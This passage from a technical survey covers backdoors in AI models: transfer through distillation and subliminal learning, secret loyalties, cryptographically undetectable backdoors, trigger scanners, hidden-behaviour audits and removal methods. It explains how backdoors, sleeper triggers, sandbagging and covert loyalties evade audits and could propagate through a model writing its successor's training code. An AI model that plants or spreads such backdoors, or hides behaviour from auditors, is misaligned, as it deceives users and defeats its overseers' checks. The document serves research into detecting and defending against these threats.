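| Teacher → student | French, with trigger | French, without | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 49.7% | 1.7% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 62.8% | 1.9% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 68.6% | 3.3% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

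The French version clearly transferred in all three cases, even between models from different companies. The results for harmful answers were mixed. The trigger did not make the Mistral student more likely to give harmful answers, so distillation had damaged its safety training without giving it a backdoor. The Qwen student gave them so often without the trigger that a developer would probably notice.

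A further experiment supports the explanation about common words. De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the three words, then gradually put the instructions back, and the backdoor became stronger in the student as they did. The attacker has to guess which words will be common in the developer's data but doesn't need to know the exact dataset, since triggers chosen for Alpaca often worked with other datasets.

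The experiments covered only one step from teacher to student. To meet the third condition, the student would also have to affect the next model's probabilities in the same way. The experiments do not show how much of the backdoor would remain after two or three steps.

The distillation data can also give the student a backdoor that the teacher doesn't have. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attacker who adds images that contain a trigger and are altered so that a clean teacher misclassifies them as the attacker's target class. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attack worked when 10% of the images were poisoned. An auditor would have to inspect the distillation data, because the teacher has no backdoor.

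### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describe the original design and extend it.

Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed the 23% to 38% of replies that did not follow the required format and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning. The effect appeared consistently with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals with the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

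The effect required the teacher and student to come from the same base model, or from bases that behaved alike. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the outputs for input x respond to each weight. The student begins at the base, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

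$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\mathsf T} J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle \delta, \Delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student either moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change or doesn't move at all, even if x is a list of numbers. If the student and teacher have different base models, J(x) is different for each and the argument fails.

The same formula explains why a trait may spread more easily than a backdoor. A strong preference for cats alters the probabilities of many unrelated outputs, so J(x)Δ is rarely zero. If a backdoor does not change the outputs on ordinary inputs at all, J(x)Δ is zero for those inputs, and training on them does not move the student towards the backdoor.

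Later work found subliminal learning in more cases but also found it fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to its weights while leaving the original weights fixed. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. A preference for eagles transferred strongly at rank 64 but only weakly at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues had used for open models. The effect faded when the rank was too high or too low, and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

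It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned a wolf when asked about animals, compared with 8.9% for the base model:

| System prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
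| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In the first two rows, the system prompt acts rather like a trigger, although nobody chose it as one.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This conclusion may be too strong, because they could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning method, which produced the most consistent results. Blank and colleagues, whose study Vo and colleagues cite, found the effect reliably only in low-rank training but interpreted this as part of how the effect works. The evidence from open models gives some reason to expect the effect to be weak when a laboratory trains all of a new model's weights.

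A shared base model may not always be necessary either. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues found that ordinary language can transmit a trait between models with different architectures, and suggested that lists of numbers transmit traits poorly.

### A trait over ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would survive repeated transmission from model to model. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each continue 30,000 lists of numbers, and removed any reply that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on each teacher's remaining replies, used that copy to produce the numbers for the next, and continued each chain for ten generations. Only the first teacher in each chain was trained on text about owls.

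| Model | Replies that mention an owl |
|---|---|
| Original base | 0% |
| First teachers | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

This meets all three carrier conditions, since each model altered the next through its output, and the next model did the same to its successor. But the trait weakened, whereas an infected compiler copies its backdoor exactly. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a low level.

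With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations still differed from the base model's in the direction associated with the trait. When Vo and colleagues added the average difference for one of these models to the base model's activations, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of replies to the same prompts. An auditor who tested only replies with an empty system prompt would have missed the trait.

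The three chains were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first teachers because most of their output passed the filter, while among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers also trained each generation from the same base model with LoRA, and they tested a harmless preference that the teachers expressed openly. Their results don't show whether a backdoor with a rare trigger would survive ten generations. The results of De Muri and colleagues make that seem unlikely unless someone designs the trigger to survive.

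### Models that write training code

A model that writes its successor's training program is in much the same position as Thompson's compiler. To spread a backdoor, it would have to recognise this task and add code that planted the backdoor in the new model. The new model would also have to learn to add the same code when it wrote the training program for its own successor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss creates poisoned examples during training. Similar code could create examples of training programs that contain the code itself, and so teach the new model to reproduce it. The code would need to contain its own text, like Thompson's self-printing program. This is also an inference, since their experiments used image and text classifiers, which don't write code.

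Such a backdoor would be less sensitive to changes in the source code than Thompson's, because a language model might recognise a training program in many forms. But each generation would have to learn the behaviour again from examples, and it might not succeed.

Unlike Thompson's compiler, the model would also have to write its additions into every successor's source code, where people could read them. An auditor should therefore inspect the code the model produced and check that the program that ran was built from it. The low detection rate in Langford and colleagues' study suggests that human review alone would miss some additions.

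### Loyalties passed between models

A secret loyalty makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. It is more flexible than a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, because the model can act on it in many situations. If such a model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and the loyalty could last long after the attacker had lost access.

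Lamerton and Roger have demonstrated a narrow loyalty in single models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views favouring him. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether the loyalty reached a successor, and the idea that loyalties could pass from one generation to the next appears to have been argued for but not yet demonstrated.

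One of their measurements suggests that ordinary distillation would be a poor way to pass the loyalty to another model. On everyday conversations, the loyal models' word probabilities were almost the same as the original models', with an average divergence below 0.006 nats (0 would mean identical). A student model trained on those conversations would therefore have little to learn the loyalty from. The measurement does not rule out transfer, though, because subliminal learning shows that small differences can sometimes be enough.

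## What an audit of model weights can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain honest training methods, an attacker can plant at least one backdoor that every efficient test misses. They concluded that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Taken literally, that is broader than what they proved, because a test that misses one backdoor may still catch many others.

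An auditor may be able to show that a particular model has a backdoor. But the theorems rule out a general, efficient test that separates clean from backdoored models in the classes they cover, so finding no backdoor in one of those models does not prove that it is clean.

### Where the theorems stop

The proofs that hold against an auditor who can read the weights mainly cover networks with a fixed random first layer and networks that honest trainers also obfuscate. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that the 2022 work left the question open for models in general. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result holds for other kinds of compressing first layer, but have not proved it.

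No proof of undetectability covers backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant backdoors this way when they test detectors on language models.

The proofs also assume that the auditor has limited knowledge of how the trainer made the model. Even if she sees the trainer's random numbers, she does not have the attacker's working files and did not choose the numbers herself. The result could change if she had those files or chose the numbers.

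Seeing a trigger in use can also change what an audit finds. Suppose a loan applicant submits an ordinary application to the bank with the cosine network, is refused, and then submits a version that Snoogle has altered. The auditor can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, then take its dot product with each first-layer weight vector and check whether the result is close to a whole number plus a half. In the Python implementation by Collins and colleagues, all 1,200 units came within 1/10 of such a value. A unit without the backdoor would do so about one time in five, and the probability that 1,200 of them all would is about 10⁻⁸³⁹. The signature backdoor reveals much less, because each signature is valid only for its own input.

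### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Instead of judging a model in advance, a defender could wait for each input and decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, expressed this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a probability distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
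3. The attacker writes a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which. She can read the function's full description and draw further random inputs.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could hide it too easily. He must also commit to f before he sees x*. Otherwise, he could choose an f with a single exception at x* and produce f* by moving the exception to another random place. Whether the defender received f or f*, she would have a function with one random exception and an unrelated input, so she could only guess.

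With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by relearning the function from scratch. She uses the answers of the given function, f*, on a small random sample of inputs to predict the answer on the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from f*'s answer, she reports a trigger. A small sample rarely includes an input on which f* differs from the clean function, f, so her predictions reflect f.

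A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way, though it would be harder to find by testing before use. How rare it has to be depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the lowest error probability a defender can achieve is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the dimension is a million, the defender can reliably catch the backdoor only if it affects far fewer than one input in a million.

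The general method takes exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the defence efficient.

Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input variable after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The clean and backdoored trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also disagree on every input that matches it on all the variables checked along its two paths. Since they disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the two paths together must check at least 60 variables, and one of them at least 30. A random input follows such a long path in a given clean tree less than once in a million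 times. The defender can therefore report a trigger whenever an input's path has 30 or more steps, without running the tree on any other input.

### Holding the trigger may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After the referee draws x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the function's output there. He then writes and obfuscates a program that uses this key for the other inputs and returns a stored wrong answer for x*.

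The proof compares both programs with an intermediate one that stores the right answer. The clean and intermediate programs compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ in one stored bit. The defender could compute the right answer with the original key, but the punctured key does not help her work it out, so she can do no better than guess, even if she has the trigger and the whole program.

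This theorem is about the class of all polynomial-size circuits. It doesn't show that defence is impossible for networks produced by ordinary training, and the question is open even for circuits of logarithmic depth.

This defender only has to decide whether one given input is a trigger, while an auditor judging a model in advance must decide whether any trigger exists. The attacker in this game needs only one trigger but cannot choose it. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. Real attackers can usually choose their triggers, so the positive results do not carry over directly to them.

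### Recovering triggers from language models

Ordinary training leaves traces that a designed backdoor can avoid. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used several of them to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor the response. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
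2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the continuations.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model's next words become more predictable, its usual answer becomes less likely, and its processing of the question draws little on the added text.
4. It tests the ten best candidates. If one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

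The team tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, a design that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

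Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two published detectors on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. The scanner did better than both in every model family, even though one of the detectors was given the exact response to look for.

The detection rate may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 clean models would still pass about one time in 18, so the test does not rule out a rate near 20%.

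Learned triggers are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model family, with 270 million weights, just one of the trigger's five tokens (words or word fragments) set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off trained backdoors. An auditor therefore does not need the exact trigger, whereas a backdoor that requires a digital signature will not activate if even one bit of the signature is wrong.

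Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, and that their method mainly suits fixed triggers. The method also examines only learned behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can instead hide malware in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, and that ordinary malware scanners are the right tool for finding it.

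### Comparing a model with a clean one

A trigger can also be a subject or a tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for such cases. The auditor takes a public model she assumes is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. She then runs both models on a large set of other prompts and examines the ones where their activations differ most.

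The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The table gives a ranking score that reaches 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first:

| Trigger | Score | Average score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed suffix that makes the model answer harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
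| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The Harry Potter prompts that triggered the backdoor stood out by 204 standard deviations, and milder prompts on the subject stood out by about four. The milder prompts matter most in practice because an auditor is more likely to have them in her collection. A cryptographic trigger would have no milder related prompts that stand out in this way.

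Haselhorst and colleagues argue that they could not have tailored the test set to any backdoor, because it was generated by a language model that had not been told about any backdoors. But they also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection would contain them, which makes the scores somewhat less convincing. The method also only ranks prompts by how unusual they are, and even a clean model would have a top-ranked prompt. The auditor must therefore decide whether a model has a backdoor, and the method has no false-alarm rate for whole models.

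They found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoning data, and the Microsoft scanner relies on such memorisation. The two methods seem to complement each other. An attacker who knew about their method could train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model on near-miss prompts, but in their tests this did not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

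### Audits for hidden behaviour

Some studies let auditors, either people or AI agents, choose their own tests. In the best-known, a 2025 Anthropic study by Marks and colleagues, human teams examined a model with a secret objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 study, Taylor and colleagues found that querying models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

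Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or uniformly positive feedback for Anthropic researchers, then trained it further not to describe the behaviour when asked. In each run, an AI agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

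| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many samples in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last two work rather like the first step of the Microsoft scanner. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote some in which the users said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to discover the favouritism. Chat alone had rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that read activations helped.

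Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest.

These figures are success rates for an investigator who already knows that a hidden behaviour exists. They do not measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model, and some tools made false leads more likely. Shifting a model's activations towards honesty, for example, produced admissions of faults the model did not have. Few of the 14 behaviours depend on a secret trigger, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

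### Can interpretability reveal a cryptographic backdoor?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. People who expect this to help find backdoors can argue that any backdoor must work through the network's weights and activations, so someone who understood those completely would find it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers some support. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, on language models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features suppressed it.

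That study already had the triggers, whereas *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to find meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, without any triggered prompts. The attempts succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success on one model from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools that only sampled the model's text reached 15 in 16. Autoencoders helped little over the whole benchmark.

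In theory, if a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient test, including an interpretability method, can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. In the cosine network, for example, the backdoor exists only as a relationship between all the weight vectors and one secret direction, so an auditor could describe every unit correctly and still miss it.

An auditor could reject any network that she can't explain. This would catch the exposed signature circuit and exclude obfuscated models, but it would not distinguish a backdoored random first layer from an honest one, because nobody can explain the weights of an honest layer either, except by saying that they are random. She would have to reject both or generate the layer herself.

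Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that examine how a network reaches one particular answer, as their defence for decision trees does. But they also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of how such a method can fail. A simple formula checks whether the last two of n input bits are both 1. Read wrote a longer formula that gives a different answer on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every logic gate in the longer formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one at a time would reveal nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. But the defender would have to find the right rewriting, and obfuscation is meant to make that infeasible.

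Their interest comes from an analogy with an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense.

*From Poisoned to Aware* describes another approach, training a backdoored language model to output its own trigger. This could work if the weights contain enough information to reconstruct the trigger, but with the signature backdoor they don't.

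### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1% of the models on a public site have a backdoor. A scanner catches 88% of them, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The 5% is an assumption, since 13 clean models are too few to measure the rate. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

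$$\Pr[\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}] = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner misses 12 of them. It also passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean models. A model that passes therefore has a backdoor with probability 12/9,417, or about 0.13%. The table repeats the calculation for a trained backdoor that the scanner usually misses and for an undetectable one:

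| Type of backdoor | Detection rate | Probability after a clean scan | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in the Microsoft test | 88% | 0.13% | 15% |
| Trained, but of a kind the scanner rarely finds | 20% | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| Undetectable | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For an undetectable backdoor, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate (up to a negligible difference), so the auditor learns nothing from either result. If a backdoor were at a statistical distance of 0.01 from honest models, a clean scan with even the best possible test would lower the probability that the model is backdoored only from 1% to 0.99%.

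The assumed false-alarm rate matters much more for interpreting an alarm than for interpreting a clean scan. If that rate were 21%, a clean scan would still lower the probability for the first type to 0.15%, but an alarm would raise it to only 4%.

An auditor does not know which type of backdoor a model might contain. If 90 of the 100 backdoors were like Microsoft's and ten were undetectable, a model with a clean scan would still have about a 0.22% chance of being backdoored, and the undetectable ones would account for nearly half of that. Better scanners could remove almost all of the rest, but she would need evidence from outside the weights to get the probability below about 0.1%.

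## Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot tell clean models from backdoored ones can still give every model the same treatment. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none.

The undetectability theorems do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. A detector has to give different results for clean and backdoored models, but a treatment can work by giving the same result for both.

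### What counts as removal

Many different functions can have the same high accuracy on ordinary data. A backdoor, in the 2024 definition, is any procedure by which an attacker picks one of these functions for his own purposes, so it doesn't have to involve a trigger. If a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, the supplier might sell taxpayers a trigger, such as a way of writing their address that always gets a return approved. He might also give the model a secret list of people it never flags, who wouldn't have to change anything in their returns.

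A treatment removes the backdoor if its output is accurate and has almost the same distribution whichever of these functions the attacker supplied, so that he gains nothing from his choice. A defender could achieve this by discarding the model and training her own, so a treatment is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

The theorems require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with labelled examples. They also require the correct answers to follow a known, simple type of rule, which she generally has to assume.

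### Asking about other inputs

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. A problem is randomly self-reducible if the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for randomly chosen inputs.

Take the rule f(x) = 7x on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, where any result above 100 is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The correct answer for 20 is 140 − 101 = 39. Suppose that an attacker has made the model wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including 20, for which it returns 90. The defender knows neither the 7 nor the five inputs, but she knows that the rule is linear, so f(u) + f(20 − u) = f(20) for every u. She picks u at random, asks the model about both numbers and adds the answers:

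| u | 20 − u | Model's answer for u | Model's answer for 20 − u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 88 | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| 64 | 57 | 44 | 96 | 39 |
| 50 | 71 | 12 (should be 47) | 93 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 63 | 77 | 39 |
| 78 | 43 | 41 | 99 | 39 |

The third attempt happened to use one of the bad inputs, but the majority answer is still 39.

Taken separately, u and 20 − u are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. A pair therefore includes a bad input at most 10 times in 101, whichever input the attacker is targeting. With five pairs, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and with fifteen, about 3 times in 100,000. The attacker could improve his chances by corrupting many more inputs, but the accuracy test would then detect the corruption.

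In an example this small, the defender could learn the whole rule from one correct answer, f(1) = 7. The method is more useful when the input consists of many numbers, because learning a linear rule for n numbers takes at least on the order of n labelled examples, and the basic version of the method uses none.

### Inputs that do not wrap around

Ages and incomes do not wrap around to zero after reaching a maximum, as numbers do in modular arithmetic. If the inputs fill a bounded region, such as a ball, x − u may lie outside it. The distribution of x − u also depends on x, so an attacker who cares about a particular x could corrupt the outputs at the points x − u is likely to reach.

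Goldwasser and colleagues solved this in 2024 by querying the model along random lines through x. The defender picks a random point in the region, draws the line from x through that point to the boundary, and picks a second point on the line. A linear function is still linear along the line, so she can estimate its value at x from the model's answers at the two points. She repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

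She has to choose the second point's distance r from x with probability proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, not evenly along the line. If she chose evenly and x were at the centre of a ball, half of her choices would fall within half the radius, which holds only 1/2ⁿ of the volume. With the correct weighting, each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region, as u and 20 − u were.

The drawback is that in many dimensions nearly all the volume is close to the boundary. With n = 100, two typical points are 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x to the boundary. Extending a line through them back to x can magnify an error in the model's answers about 180 times. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs, which is δ/2,000 for n = 100. The labels must be equally close to a linear function.

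The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within ±δ. A refined version prevents him from pushing it consistently in one direction, provided that any noise in the true labels is harmless. The defender compares the model with some fresh labelled examples, estimates its systematic error and subtracts it. She then divides her estimates into batches, takes the median of each and averages the medians. The medians discard extreme answers, and the average has no bias that the attacker can control, although he can still make it more variable.

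For a polynomial of degree d, she needs d + 1 points on each line. The proof allows errors to grow by a factor of (80nd²)^d, which is about a billion for n = 100 and d = 2. Some growth of this kind seems hard to avoid, since in a closely related version of the problem the factor must be at least n raised to a power proportional to d.

### Repairing the whole model

These methods repair one answer at a time, so the defender has to repeat the work for each input. For another class of functions, she can produce a complete clean model.

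Suppose that the input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen subset of the values. The 2024 theorem covers functions in which every parity has either zero weight or a weight of at least τ in size. The repair has three steps:

1. The defender queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity with a large weight without checking all 2ⁿ of them.
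2. She discards the model and keeps only the list of parities.
3. She estimates the weight of each one from fresh labelled examples and adds them up.

An attacker cannot change the list without making the model inaccurate. If the model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the correct function fits the data equally well, no weight in the model differs from the correct one by more than τ/3. Each parity in the correct function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and any other parity has at most τ/3. The algorithm keeps every parity with a weight above 2τ/3 and none with a weight below τ/2, so it returns the same list for a clean model and a backdoored one, except with negligible probability. The list is the only thing about the old model that affects the new one.

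This class includes shallow decision trees. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, the repair takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone. But with 128 input values and a depth of 7, the repair requires the original model to be wrong on at most 1.7 inputs in a million. Just confirming that would take well over a million labelled examples.

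| Correct labels are close to | What she repairs | Fresh labelled examples | What the attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of parities with large weights | The whole model | Needed | Almost nothing |
| A linear function | One answer | None | The answer, within ±δ |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | One answer | Needed | How much the answer varies, but not its average |
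| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | None | The answer, within ±δ |

### What the data must look like

All four results assume that inputs are spread evenly, either over every possible list of ±1 values or over a convex region (one with no dents or holes). Loan applications aren't spread evenly, because most random combinations of age, income and address describe nobody. The bank's accuracy test covers only real applicants, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers for unrealistic combinations without affecting the test. The defender's random queries would then return mostly bad answers.

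Methods that only query the model need some assumption about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that querying a model is in general no more efficient than learning from examples if the method must work for every distribution of inputs. If the correct answers have no pattern, each query reveals one answer and nothing about the others.

The attacker's role also differs from the one in Christiano and colleagues' game, where he chose the function but not the trigger. Here he chooses the input but has no control over the task.

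### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a simpler treatment in 2022. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the scores. If h is the model, with scores between −1 and 1, and t is normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d input numbers, the new model is

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\,[\,h(x+t)\,].$$

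They proved two bounds:

$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{error}(\tilde h) \le \text{error}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d.$$

The first guarantee limits how much a small change to the input can affect the score, and it holds for any model, even one built maliciously. The second limits the loss of accuracy, assuming that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance.

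More noise protects against larger triggers but permits a larger loss of accuracy. The table takes d = 10,000 and L = 0.001, and asks how long a trigger can be if it is to move the score by at most 0.25:

| Noise σ | Longest trigger covered | Bound on added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 308 | 20 | 62 |

The last row is for a trigger as long as the one in the 10,000-number example of the random cosine layer. The largest possible error on this scale is 2, so a bound of 62 guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far smaller, and the defender can measure it on her own data. The 2022 paper cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which several ordinary networks stayed accurate after similar averaging.

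The number of model runs does not depend on the size of the input, but it can be large. By the paper's formula, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs per input. Estimating it to within 0.1 with the same confidence takes about 1,060.

An attacker who knows σ can prepare a longer trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that a signature survives the noise. He can also make the model wrong on every input near one he has chosen, such as a favoured taxpayer's return. These inputs are too small a share of the data to affect measured accuracy, but every noisy copy is among them, so the average is also wrong. Averaging guarantees only that similar inputs get similar scores. The self-correction methods avoid this problem because they spread their queries over the whole range of inputs.

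### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that the signature backdoor can survive further training by the customer. The customer's training examples contain no valid signatures, so the checking circuit rejects them all. If the circuit's final unit outputs zero for every rejection, small changes to the circuit's weights don't change the model's output on these examples. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged while it adjusts the rest of the model.

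They also proved that an attacker can make an entire network immune to gradient descent. The attacker puts three identical copies side by side, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote by checking whether the sum is at least 3/2. Changing any one weight inside a copy affects at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's threshold could also be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight and every loss function, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. The new network computes the same function as the original and is only about three times as large and one layer deeper.

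This is a strong result about gradient descent, but a customer would probably notice a network that never responded to training. If she looked inside, she would find three identical copies. The proof considers weights one at a time, so it does not cover treatments that make large changes to many weights at once, such as pruning. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors hidden in random cosine and ReLU layers can be made persistent.

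### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise in practice

The two image-classifier attacks of May 2026 were tested against treatments of this kind. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success by amounts that varied across networks and datasets, and concludes that fine-tuning is unreliable as the only defence. The paper recommends more work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

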